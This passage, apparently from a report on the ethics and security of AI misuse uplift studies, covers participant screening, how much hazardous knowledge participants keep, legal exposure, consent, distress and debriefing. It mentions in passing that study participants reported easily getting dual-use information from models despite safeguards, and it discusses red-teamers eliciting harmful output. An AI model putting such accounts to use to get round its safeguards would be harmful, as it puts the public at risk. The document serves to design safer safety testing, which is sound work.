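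Ivins had also worked at the laboratory for about 21 years before the attacks. Screening at entry can only detect risks that already exist, and a participant who is harmless during a study may become dangerous ten years later.

His expert knowledge and long-term access made him more like the specialists who write an uplift study's tasks and keep its scoring guide than like its volunteers. Organisers should vet these specialists at least as strictly as they vet volunteers.

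### Deterrence and a list of names

Screening may also deter people from applying. NSABB thought this might partly explain why so few people fail the FBI check. In the invented example, if announcing a background check stopped half of the dangerous people from applying, the rate among applicants would fall to 1 in 20,000, and the check itself would then reduce it to about 1 in 38,000. But the announcement would mostly deter people who expect to fail, since someone with a clean record has little to fear from a records search.

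Accountability is a stronger argument for screening, because it doesn't depend on predicting anything. If organisers verify each participant's identity, they know whom they exposed to the material. The anthrax investigation took more than 10,000 witness interviews, 80 searches and over 5,750 grand jury subpoenas. If an attack ever resembled a study's task, investigators could start with a list of a few hundred names. Participants who know they are on the list may also be less tempted to misuse or leak anything.

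An investigation can seriously harm the people on the list, most or all of whom would be innocent. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) has a section on clearing an earlier suspect, Steven Hatfill. A list of people who have practised planning attacks could also help someone recruit them, so organisers should keep it separate from the other study records and let few people see it.

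### Unfair exclusion, privacy and false assurance

The FBI's exclusions are automatic and permanent. In 2009, a conviction counted no matter how old it was, and applicants could not explain the circumstances. The National Research Council recommended a broader appeal process that would consider these circumstances. Losing a place in an uplift study is a much smaller harm than losing a scientific career, but organisers could still let applicants correct mistakes and disregard old or irrelevant offences. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* calls for due process and protection against discriminatory profiling when managers report worrying behaviour in laboratories.

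As the checks become more thorough, they quickly become more invasive. It seems reasonable to ask participants for proof of identity before an afternoon session of hazardous planning, but much less reasonable to ask for their complete medical records. Organisers would also have to protect whatever they collected, and NSABB doubted that most universities could handle the legal and privacy problems of psychological screening.

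Thorough checks are slow, too. Medical and behavioural screening for the highest-security laboratories generally takes one to two months or longer, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. A company with only weeks before a release could draw on a pool of people it has already vetted, but the same people would see many hazardous tasks, and those who started as novices would gain experience.

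The most serious objection to screening may be that it gives false assurance. The National Research Council repeats a warning from industrial psychologists that a company could introduce an honesty test for new staff, stop using security cameras, and end up with more theft. Organisers could make the same mistake by giving vetted participants a complete attack-planning task instead of a split one. A check that might miss half of hostile participants does not justify a task that would be unacceptable with even one of them present.

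### Citizenship and export control

The nationality rule in OpenAI's 2024 study was stricter than the government's rule for handling the pathogens themselves. The FBI check excludes people who are in the country unlawfully and most nationals of states that sponsor terrorism, but not foreigners in general. A German researcher on a work visa could therefore get approval to handle anthrax but could not have joined OpenAI's study. NSABB acknowledged that information on people born abroad can be hard to get, but its answer was to screen them as rigorously as everyone else and keep welcoming them. If missing records are the problem, a minimum period of residence would address it more directly than a nationality rule, since some citizens have spent most of their lives abroad.

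Export control is a possible legal reason for a citizenship rule, though OpenAI does not mention it. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations treat technical data on weapons in a similar way. Neither set of rules restricts releases when the recipient is a citizen, permanent resident, refugee or person with asylum, but OpenAI's rule left out the last two groups.

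These regulations could affect an uplift study because they cover some technology for producing dangerous pathogens. They generally do not cover published information, which is most of what a control group reads. It is harder to tell whether they cover unpublished material, such as a scoring guide, or answers from an unfiltered model that go beyond published sources. Nobody knows in advance exactly what a model will tell a participant, so a cautious lawyer might well advise against giving foreign nationals access to one.

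Fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, is also exempt. Organisers of uplift studies may find this exemption hard to use because they withhold the most sensitive results and make participants sign non-disclosure agreements. These precautions protect the public but could make it legally harder to include foreigners.

Export control rarely justifies excluding all foreign nationals. Whether organisers need a licence depends on the technology and the person's nationality, and they can apply for one or assign tasks that involve no controlled technology. A blanket rule can also create legal problems. US law generally forbids employers to turn away refugees and people with asylum because of their citizenship status, unless another law or a government contract requires it. Research volunteers are usually not employees, but the distinction is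 less clear when a study hires its participants as staff. Organisers who cite export control should at least be able to identify the controlled technology that their tasks might release.

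## How much hazardous knowledge do participants keep?

Screening can only lower the chance that a dangerous person joins a study. If one does join, their retained knowledge determines what they could do afterwards. Retained knowledge is what a participant can recall or do after the study that they couldn't before it. An expert who already knew the answers retains nothing new, even if they remember the whole session.

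Participants could leave with several kinds of knowledge. They might remember isolated facts, such as a quantity or a supplier's name, or a plan, including the order of the steps and the reasons for rejecting other routes. After a laboratory study, they may have hands-on skill. They may also know how to find more information, such as which database was useful or what sort of question got a good answer from a model. Finally, they may have learned that something is feasible, which is easy to remember.

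Most people probably forget isolated facts within days or weeks, and lose hands-on skills over months without practice. The outline of a plan should outlast its details. People may remember for decades where to look and that something can be done, though the evidence for this is mostly historical.

### Hands-on skill

Psychologists have measured how quickly people lose skills partly because armies and hospitals train people for tasks they may not perform again for a year. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues pooled 178 results on skill loss after training and found almost no loss within a day and a loss of 1.27 standard deviations after more than a year. A loss of one standard deviation would take an average trainee down to about the 16th percentile of the group as it stood when training ended. Tatel (2023) reproduces the 1998 figures in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention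 and Decay*.

Oddly, the average loss was larger after one to seven days (1.01 standard deviations) than after one to three months (0.65), and the figure for more than a year was based on three results. Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same period, counting only tasks with a physical component. In those studies, accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the first week and by 2.51 after more than a year. The two searches found different studies, which may explain some of the gap. People may also lose memorised material quickly but keep physical skills for longer at first.

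Tatel included newer studies, for a total of 457 sources. For each month in which people rarely or never used the skill, their accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations and their speed by about 0.06. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article based on the same number of reports, converts these rates into a share of what people had gained. People lost half of their improvement in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their improvement in speed after about 13 months.

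The Cambridge laboratory trial ended in August 2025. If its participants were typical, the 95 or so who learned to grow cells would have lost half of their gain in accuracy by about March 2026. This estimate is rough because the length of the gap in practice explained about 14% of the variation in Tatel's accuracy results, and only 14 of the 493 gaps were longer than a year. People also kept real-world skills better than artificial laboratory ones, and occasional chances to perform the task seemed to slow the loss.

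Many of the Cambridge participants may have had such chances, since Hong and colleagues report that half came from biological fields. A biology student who grew cells in the trial could easily have grown them again in a course the next term.

It is unclear whether people forget complicated laboratory work faster than simple work. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, links greater mental demands to greater loss, but Tatel found some signs that people retain complex tasks better than simple ones.

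We can also learn little from these averages about how quickly someone could relearn a skill. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a first-aid and basic life-support test two years after certification. Most of the rest presumably remembered something and would have needed less than a full course to pass again. A former participant could relearn a skill by practising, watching videos and asking a model for help. The more useful measure for an uplift study would be how much sooner that person succeeds than a beginner, but researchers rarely measure this.

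None of this applies to a five-hour written session, where participants gain no hands-on skill to lose.

### Facts and plans learned with AI

Participants who use AI might remember less because they do less of the thinking themselves. If so, the group with the most dangerous tool could retain less hazardous knowledge than any other group. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI use reduces retention.

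Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 Brazilian business students to prepare a short presentation on a topic in AI, either with ChatGPT or without any AI assistant. On a surprise multiple-choice test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%. Only 85 of the 120 took the test. The ChatGPT group had studied for less time, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8, but a smaller gap in scores remained after adjusting for study time.

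Barcaui interprets the result as faster forgetting, but nobody tested the students when they finished studying. The paper's forgetting curves start both groups at 100%. The ChatGPT group may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate. The test also covered all the topics, although each student presented only one, so it measured more than students' memory of their own work.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. On a test straight afterwards, students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On another test a week later, taken without AI, they were still 5.1 points ahead, so about three-quarters of the advantage had lasted.

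How the students used AI seemed to matter. Those who mostly asked it to explain things kept their gains on the knowledge test. Those who mostly had it write for them produced somewhat better essays at the time, but lost that advantage when they had to write alone. The students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Two further experiments suggest that people can remember little of what they write with AI. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had workers write two professional briefs with AI. Three days later, those who had used an ordinary chat interface recalled the topic 45.6% of the time for one brief and 38.0% for the other. Many people dropped out before the recall test. Everyone had used AI, so the experiment cannot show how much they would have remembered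 without it.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to think of solutions to everyday problems and write a sentence about each. A week later, participants recognised 97.6% of the solutions they had produced alone and 87.9% of those for which AI had supplied both the idea and the sentence. These rates overstate how much they remembered, because they also claimed to recognise about a quarter of the solutions they had never seen. Recognising a sentence is also much easier than recalling it. The experiment made copying unusually passive, because people using the chatbot had to paste its text and could only delete from it.

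Participants were much worse at remembering where an idea had come from. When AI had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the participant correctly identified the idea's source only 37.7% of the time. A participant in an uplift study could forget that a step was an unverified suggestion from a model and later treat it as something they had checked. The knowledge they kept would then be less reliable, but it could still be harmful, because someone acting on a wrong step might have an accident.

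The timing in Contractor and Reyes' experiment is close to that of a written uplift study. Participants in OpenAI's 2024 experiment spent only about 20 to 30 minutes on each task. They needed a good written answer and had no reason to prepare for a later test, so they probably learned less per task than students who could win money for correct test answers. Some of those with GPT-4 relied on it exclusively. But a task about mass harm may be more memorable than one about carbon capture, and none of these experiments used frightening material.

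Eight weeks of laboratory work should leave a stronger memory, because participants return to the same problem day after day, fail, and have to work out why. Barcaui reviews learning research suggesting that spaced practice and struggling for an answer both help people remember. If AI removes some of that struggle, the internet-only control group could remember more than the group with AI. Organisers therefore have no good reason to treat the control group as safer after a study ends.

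Barcaui also discusses the "Google effect", a 2011 finding that people with easy access to information tend to remember where to find it instead of the information itself. An attacker who has forgotten every detail of a procedure but remembers which source had it can recover the details in minutes.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The US government ran something like an uplift study in the 1960s, without AI, and there is a record of what happened to the participants afterwards. Officials worried that an unknown number of other countries, each an "Nth country", would acquire nuclear weapons. In spring 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed such weapons, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates, to produce a credible design using only public sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular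 job at the laboratory. The work took three years instead of the expected one.

According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, all three received the clearance required for secret weapons work. The rules of the experiment forbade them to look at anything secret, but the law treated any design information they created as "born classified", so they needed clearance to know their own designs.

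Managers also kept the physicists apart from the rest of the laboratory and let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. This mainly protected the experiment, because a weapons designer's reaction to an idea could have unintentionally revealed whether it was right. It also limited what the physicists learned, since someone with an unconfirmed design knows much less than someone whose design has been confirmed.

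The laboratory gave up that protection after Dobson and Selden's final briefing at Livermore, when a senior designer told them that their weapon would have worked, with a force comparable to the Hiroshima bomb. Organisers of an uplift study would give up the same protection if they told participants which of their answers were correct.

The two physicists spent months briefing cleared officials, including at the CIA and the State Department. Their reports are still heavily redacted. Reviewers also withheld the list of public books and articles the two men had used, presumably because it would save a reader a lot of searching. This is a strong precedent for treating knowledge of where to look as hazardous in itself.

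Dobson left weapons work and taught physics at a college in Wisconsin. Selden spent his career developing weapons and became the US Air Force's chief scientist. Decades later, both could still tell journalists about some of the sources they had consulted and how the work had gone, and both were concerned about nuclear terrorism. The National Security Archive's account mentions no leak or misuse by any of the three participants, but three carefully selected people are too few to show that such a study is safe.

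*1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) notes that the participants also began the experiment knowing the most important nuclear secret, that a bomb could be built. Nobody could have withheld this from them. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project, told Congress in 1945 that the world's scientists had learned more from the explosion itself than they could have from anything else. The laboratory later treated only two facts about the experiment as unclassified: the physicists had used only public sources, and they had succeeded. Anyone who heard those two facts learned that a small team could succeed using only public sources, and is unlikely to forget it.

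The experiment is better evidence of what participants remember than of how much they remember. Someone who spends three years solving a problem will remember far more of it than someone who spends half an hour assembling an answer. The physicists were also unusually able. The laboratory's spokesman suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, and placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics.

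### A model of expected harm

Retention matters only in combination with other things, and a simple formula makes the combination explicit:

Expected harm = number of people exposed × chance that a given person has ill intent × share of the hazardous knowledge retained × added chance of success over public sources × size of the harm

The added chance of success compares a dangerous person who remembers everything from the study with the same person working at home from public sources, so it is not the same as uplift. The Cambridge trial found little uplift on its core tasks, yet people in both groups learned to grow cells. Conversely, a study could find large uplift from a model that is already on sale, but give its participants almost nothing they could not get by subscribing to it.

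Exposure accumulates across studies. If ten developers each ran four studies a year with 100 people in each, they would expose 4,000 people a year to hazardous knowledge. If 1 in 19,000 were dangerous, as among admitted applicants in the earlier invented screening example, the studies would expose roughly one dangerous person every five years. The chance of exposing at least one in any given year would be about 19%.

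That is probably more studies than developers now run, though companies may run some they never disclose. OpenAI raised the issue of accumulation when it chose its sample size, but a single developer can control only its own share of the total.

The harm from one dangerous participant every five years could be catastrophic or trivial. The next table gives the expected deaths for each year of studies. All its inputs are invented, including the assumption that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people.

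| Share retained | Added chance of 1 in 100 | Added chance of 1 in 10,000 | Added chance of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 11 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The number of dangerous people is the same in every cell, but the expected number of deaths ranges from 105 a year to one in a thousand years. Nobody could defend the studies at the highest figure, though few people would object to them at the lowest.

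The chance of ill intent and the size of the harm are also very uncertain, and an error in either would change every cell by the same factor. But organisers can do little about them. Screening only halved the chance of ill intent in the invented example, and the size of the harm depends mainly on the threat being studied. The retained share and the added chance depend much more on what participants do in the study, so they largely determine which designs are acceptable. If either is close to zero, the expected harm is too, regardless of how many people take part.

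The added chance probably matters more than the retained share. The retained share might realistically range from 5% to 50%, a factor of ten, while the added chance could easily differ by a factor of thousands between a public exam question and a full attack plan written with an unfiltered model.

Multiplying by the share retained is also a simplification, because keeping half of the knowledge does not give half of the added chance. A participant who forgets one essential step may be no better off than before, while one who remembers little except which approach fails may have kept the most valuable part.

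The forgetting experiments probably underestimate what a dangerous participant would keep, because most of their participants had little reason to memorise the material. Someone who enrolled to learn how to cause harm would pay close attention, rehearse the important points and write them down soon afterwards, and could retain close to 100% of the material. Forgetting protects much better against someone who joins innocently and becomes dangerous years later. Unless they had kept practising, they should have forgotten most of the details and lost much of the hands-on skill by then, but they would probably still know that the task was feasible.

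For many written tasks, taking part may add very little to the chance of later misuse. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information from AI models despite the safeguards. The models alone often scored higher than novices who used them. Someone who wanted the information a year later would usually do better to ask a current model than to rely on memory. This argument is much weaker when the study uses a model the public cannot use, or when participants practise in a laboratory.

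The added risk can also accumulate across studies. Splitting tasks among participants protects only within one study, so a person who joins studies at several developers might collect the missing pieces. Developers could prevent this by comparing their lists of tasks and participants, but that would reduce participants' privacy.

Reusing participants has a similar drawback. If the ten developers shared a pool and each person took part in four studies, they would expose 1,000 people a year instead of 4,000. That is safer only if each person's retained knowledge, weighted by how useful it is to an attacker, rises less than fourfold. It might if the tasks are unrelated, but repeated practice on similar tasks, like that of the ten people who worked for two months in Zhang and colleagues' study, could raise it fourfold or more.

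### Testing what participants keep

A follow-up test could replace one of these guesses with a measurement. OpenAI, Zhang and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues do not describe any later test of what their participants remembered or could do. The last follow-up in the Cambridge trial took place on the trial's final day.

A follow-up would be fairly easy after a laboratory study with harmless materials. Organisers could randomly assign the people who had succeeded at a task to return after three, six or twelve months and try it again without help. Each person should return only once, because the attempt is practice and would inflate any later result. Organisers should also ask participants whether they have used the skill in the meantime, and give the same task to a new group of novices to see how much faster former participants succeed.

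About 95 participants in the Cambridge trial grew cells successfully, which would give about 32 for each of the three delays. If 30% failed to return, roughly the dropout rate in Barcaui's experiment, about 22 would remain in each group. If half succeeded, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way. That is imprecise, but enough to tell whether nearly everyone keeps the skill or nearly everyone loses it.

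Hazardous written tasks are harder to follow up safely, because testing what participants remember would refresh their knowledge. The most informative test would ask them to write down everything they remember, but recalling something helps to fix it in memory. A review that Barcaui cites found consistent benefits from recall practice across 50 classroom experiments. A recognition test like the one Zindulka and colleagues used would show participants the hazardous material again.

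Researchers could make a memory test less risky by giving it only once, to a small random sample, at the original secure site, without telling participants whether their answers were right. A safer option would be to include a harmless planning task of similar length and difficulty in the original session, and test only participants' memory of that task. Participants could agree beforehand to a follow-up without being told that it would test their memory, since a warning might lead them to memorise the hazardous tasks as well. The result would still only be an estimate of how much hazardous material they remember, and it would probably be too low if people remember alarming things better than dull ones.

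## What are participants owed before, during and after the study?

Whether organisers can call participants back, for a memory test or anything else, depends on what they agreed to at the start. Misuse uplift studies are demanding for volunteers, who play an attacker under observation, promise not to talk about it, and leave with knowledge that might one day look suspicious. In return, organisers mostly owe them the ordinary duties of research ethics, but containment makes several of these harder to meet.

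### Consent to a task that nobody can show in advance

The Common Rule requires researchers to give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. That includes the study's purpose, length, procedures and foreseeable risks, and how far its records will stay confidential. Organisers of a hazardous study can't simply show applicants the task, because anyone who then declined would leave knowing what it was.

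Researchers can describe the type of task to participants without giving its details. A consent form could say that participants will spend five hours working out how somebody might kill large numbers of people with a biological agent, that they may read about how victims would die, and that they may use a model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. This description would not help an attacker, and most people would know from it whether they could stand the work. A form that called the same session "research on AI and biology" would be accurate but would leave out the facts most likely to make someone refuse.

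People who do similar work want this kind of warning. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate online content, label data or test AI systems for harmful output, and interviewed 22. Some had expected an easy job and found it wasn't. They wanted employers to tell recruits what they would see, what they would have to do and how it might affect them. One suggested asking new workers what they were comfortable with and offering them other tasks. An uplift study could do the same if applicants rule out topics before they are randomly assigned to groups. If people could swap topics afterwards, the groups would no longer be comparable.

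Withholding information is easier to justify when it protects the experiment. Organisers may want to hide the scoring method, the result they expect or the name of the model, which Gupta and colleagues replaced with an alias. This seems acceptable if the missing information would not change a reasonable person's decision to take part and the organisers say on the consent form that they are withholding something. They should not hide who is paying for the study, since some people would refuse to help a particular AI company.

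The order of briefing, consent and non-disclosure agreements also matters. Participants who sign a non-disclosure agreement before being briefed promise secrecy about something they don't yet understand, but a full briefing before signing lets them decline and then talk about what they learned. Organisers could ask for consent in two steps, giving everyone a general description and then giving a fuller one to those who have passed vetting and signed a short agreement that covers only the briefing. OpenAI trained its participants in conjunction with the consent process, and its account doesn't make clear which came first. Consent should come first, because some of the training was itself sensitive.

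The consent form should describe monitoring more specifically than "We will record your activity." In the computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues, participants recorded their best guesses, confidence and notes as they worked. The researchers then used language models to help sort these entries into 28 kinds of behaviour, including some related to feelings and safety. A volunteer might accept a log of web searches but object to a machine classifying their moods, so the form should mention both.

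The consent form should also tell participants that they could later come under suspicion. Their names will be on a list of people who have practised planning an attack, and investigators may want to talk to them if a similar attack ever happens. Many volunteers would probably accept this risk, but few would think of it themselves.

Consent means less when participants are employees. Most of the people who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were employees. Organisers who use staff can have someone other than a line manager recruit them, and can pay them for the whole session even if they leave halfway through.

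### Distress

Researchers have hardly measured distress among uplift participants, so the closest evidence comes from AI red teaming. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teamers face a strain that content moderators mostly don't, because red-teamers play a malicious person and help create the material. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) likewise points to the "antagonistic imagination" that the job requires.

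Some of the evidence in Pendse and colleagues' position paper comes from work very different from typing at a desk, such as killing in combat and working in a slaughterhouse. A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is more relevant. Participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real, and still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker when the learner communicated only by text. A written uplift task is closer to the text version, and usually has no victim on the screen. Stress during a session is also a much smaller harm than stress that lasts.

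The *AURA* interviews suggest some lasting effects. People described intrusive thoughts, guilt outside working hours and "moral injury", the distress of having acted against one's own values. Some could feel worse about themselves the better they were at getting a model to produce something harmful. In the survey, average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, but people with more hours of exposure slept worse (the correlation was 0.36 for weekly exposure and 0.43 for continuous hours in a day). Only nine of the 67 respondents were red-teamers, most respondents came through referrals, and there was no comparison group, so Zhang, Amores and colleagues can show that these problems occur but not how often red teaming causes them.

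Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that people who red-teamed Anthropic's models felt positively about the work. Those people could pick topics within their own tolerance, whereas an uplift study assigns the topic.

There are better numbers for content moderators. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company, and 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. People who are already distressed may find more of what they see distressing, which could explain part of the gap. (Pendse and colleagues cite a figure of 93.1% from an earlier survey, which is hard to square with the 34.6% that Spence and DeMarco give for previous work.)

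*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring. It tracked 311 moderators in a resilience programme at TaskUs, an outsourcing company. Their average score for secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's trauma, was 21.1 in their first three months and 21.2 about a year later, on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose slightly and resilience fell slightly. But the company employed the researchers and had screened the moderators before hiring them, and the study had no comparison group. Only 131 people had a third measurement, and the most distressed may have been among those who left. Some moderators do suffer severe harm. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with post-traumatic stress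 disorder, though we can't tell from a single case how common such harm is.

Most uplift participants have much less exposure than any of these workers. They read technical text for an afternoon, while a moderator may look at violence and child abuse for years. In an uplift study, the scorers' work is the most like moderation because they read one attack plan after another, and organisers should include them in any welfare checks.

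For years, psychologists have asked ordinary volunteers to invent harmful acts, usually revenge on an unfair neighbour or colleague. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas, 2025) reviews this work. Some participants write that they will not think of anything unethical, or propose talking to the neighbour instead. Others may enjoy playing with taboo ideas in safety. The review also cites evidence that violent thoughts rarely lead to violent acts. But inventing a prank on a neighbour is much milder than planning an epidemic.

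Studies that use mock attacks are closer in subject to misuse uplift studies. In *Detecting Concealed Information from Groups Using a Dynamic Questioning Approach*, 105 students in Cologne played members of a terrorist network and chose a place to attack. The experimenters never said what type of attack it would be, and a university ethics committee approved the study. In *Concealed information revealed by involuntary eye movements on the fringe of awareness*, volunteers chose a mock terror target and spent about 20 minutes learning the person's face, name and place of residence. In *Interviewing Suspects in Denial*, 88 people acted out the preparations for an attack, which included collecting a locker code from an accomplice. The researchers judged that national and institutional guidelines did not require ethical approval. These experiments show that people can play a terrorist without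 learning anything technical, but they tested ways of questioning people and detecting lies, so they are weak evidence about how the volunteers felt later.

The evidence is all indirect, but it gives little reason to expect that an afternoon of hazardous planning would cause lasting psychological harm to most adults who knew what they were agreeing to. It is much less reassuring about tasks that last for weeks, or about people with a personal history of violence or loss.

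### When the material itself is a crime

Participants in Britain face a legal risk that most won't have heard of. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect or record information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, or to possess a document containing it. Since April 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such a document on the internet. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to show that the person had a terrorist purpose.

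A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence, and the Act lists academic research and journalism as examples. Participants in a university study should be well protected, because the section covers actions "for the purposes of" academic research and doesn't require the person to be an academic. A company's trial to decide whether to release a model fits the wording less well. The list of excuses is not exhaustive, so a court might well accept safety testing too, but participants shouldn't have to bear the risk that it won't.

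The rule on viewing also matters for the control group's web searches. It matters even more for participants who get curious and keep searching at home, because the excuse that protected them in the session may not cover it. Organisers should tell participants this plainly and keep all documents on the study's own computers, so that no one takes a copy home.

In 2008, police arrested a master's student at the University of Nottingham over an al-Qaeda training manual that the student had downloaded from a US government website for research. They held the student for several days, released them without charge and later paid £20,000 in a settlement. Universities UK, which represents British universities, afterwards advised its members to have ethics officers register security-sensitive research, store the material on a secure university server and act as the first contact for police enquiries.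 The University of Edinburgh, on its *counter terrorism and security* page, also strongly advises staff and students to get ethics approval before accessing terrorism-related material and to use the university's secure storage. An uplift study can likewise name a person who can confirm to the police, at any hour, that someone was a participant.

US law is less threatening to participants because it depends much more on intent. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), it is a crime to teach or demonstrate how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about it, if the person doing so intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular recipient intends to use it for one. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the law covers biological weapons, applies to companies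 as well as individuals, and carries up to 20 years in prison. Congress took several years to pass it, partly because of worries about free speech.

This provision does not cover reading or possessing the material. A participant who hands a plan to a scorer is arguably distributing information, but without the criminal intent. The same is true of organisers who teach volunteers in good faith. But organisers who learn that a participant plans to carry out an attack and keep giving that person material could meet the second condition. Other laws still apply to anyone who handles actual pathogens or helps a terrorist group.

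### What a Certificate of Confidentiality protects

A promise of confidentiality does not stop a court from demanding research records. Boston College promised former members of Northern Irish paramilitary groups that it would keep their recorded interviews secret until they died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed some of the recordings on behalf of British police, and the courts ordered the college to hand over material.

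US researchers can get stronger protection from a Certificate of Confidentiality, which the federal government issues under the Public Health Service Act. Without the participant's consent, a researcher who holds one must refuse to disclose identifiable, sensitive information about that participant in any federal, state or local legal proceeding, and courts cannot admit the information as evidence. The government must issue certificates for federally funded research that collects such information. Privately funded projects have to apply, and officials might decide that a test of an AI company's model is too far from health research to qualify.

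The certificate has important gaps:

- It does not block reports that other laws require, such as reports of child abuse or, in some states, threats of violence.
- It protects the researchers' records but not a copy on the participant's own laptop, or anything the participant tells a friend.
- It does nothing to prevent theft or leaks.
- It does not make an illegal act legal.

Since 2017, a certificate of confidentiality has also restricted voluntary disclosure, so an organiser of a hazardous study who warned the police about a participant might be breaking the law unless another law required the warning. The simplest solution is to use the exception for consent. Participants would agree at the start that organisers may report a credible threat, and the consent form would explain what counts as one. British researchers have no equivalent certificate.

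### Monitoring, secrecy and the right to leave

There are good scientific and security reasons for monitoring participants, but it also burdens them. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues recorded chat logs and search histories throughout, and blocked email and messaging on the study's devices to stop participants from getting outside help. Anyone who spends four hours under these conditions needs some way to reach a family member, and must be able to leave without asking permission from the person watching the screen.

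Under the Common Rule, participants can stop at any time without penalty or loss of benefits they are otherwise entitled to. Those who leave a hazardous study will still know what they have read, and the organisers will still expect them to keep it secret. The consent form should therefore explain that withdrawal ends the tasks and the monitoring but not the duty of confidentiality.

Deleting the data of people who withdraw is more difficult. US guidance generally lets researchers keep what they collected before someone left. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, except where this would seriously impair the research. That exception makes statistical sense because if everyone who found the work hopeless could erase their results, the remaining participants would look more capable than the original group, and the comparison between a study's two arms could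 be wrong. In the Cambridge trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them in the main analysis as not having completed the tasks.

Organisers could largely reconcile participants' withdrawal with the need to keep records by storing different kinds of record separately. They could delete welfare questionnaires and screen recordings on request. Participants could withdraw their scores for a short period, after which organisers would remove the names and keep the scores. Organisers would have to keep a minimal security record, with a name, a date and the type of task, for a fixed number of years, because its purpose is to show who saw what. They should tell participants about the security record before they join, since participants would otherwise reasonably assume that withdrawing removes it.

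Non-disclosure agreements can be worse for participants than monitoring because they continue after the study. Pendse and colleagues worry that such agreements, together with contract work, make it risky for red-teamers to talk about their mental health or ask for better conditions. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who were concerned about confidentiality when using wellbeing services were more distressed, though the distress may have come first. Participants who believe an agreement stops them from telling a therapist why they are sleeping badly lose the most obvious source of help.

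A confidentiality agreement can protect the hazardous content without silencing participants. It should cover the tasks, the answers and the model's output, and expressly allow participants to say that they took part, describe how it made them feel, and talk to a doctor or lawyer. They should also be free to complain to the review board, a regulator or the police. The Common Rule already forbids consent forms that make people waive their legal rights, and a separate contract shouldn't do so either. Some complaints will involve hazardous details, so the board needs at least one member who can receive them securely.

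### Debriefing without the answers

In an ordinary experiment, researchers use the debriefing to tell participants everything that was hidden from them. In a study of AI misuse uplift, that would include the correct answers, which have to stay secret. The researchers can still explain why they ran the study, who paid for it, what they were comparing and when they expect to publish. They should also tell participants that they are withholding the answers, and why.

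Research on debriefing mostly concerns deception, and the results are mixed. When Milgram surveyed participants in his original obedience experiments, 84% were glad they had taken part and only about 1% were sorry. This does not show that they were unharmed, and the psychologist Gina Perry later found that many of them had gone home without learning that the shocks were fake. In a 1975 experiment, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people false scores on a test of judgement and then told them the scores were invented. Participants still rated their own ability partly by the false scores. A fuller debriefing, which explained how such impressions survive correction, largely removed the effect.

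Debriefing can sometimes correct a false belief by giving people a reason to stop believing it, but it cannot undo hazardous knowledge, because that knowledge is true. Participants may also leave with a false belief about themselves, such as that being good at the task makes them a bad person. A fuller debriefing might help with that. Organisers could explain that people who do well are following instructions, often with a model's help, and that police officers at a maximum-security prison outscored the inmates in one study of malevolent ideas reviewed by Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues.

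Actors have a related practice called de-roling, in which they deliberately separate themselves from a character after a performance. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could use separate computer profiles for the role, or meet to talk about how the work felt and which strategies had succeeded. An uplift study would need to change the second idea, because participants with split tasks who compare strategies may put together the plan that the organisers had deliberately divided. A group session could safely cover feelings, but anything about the tasks belongs in a private conversation.

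A workable closing sequence might look like this:

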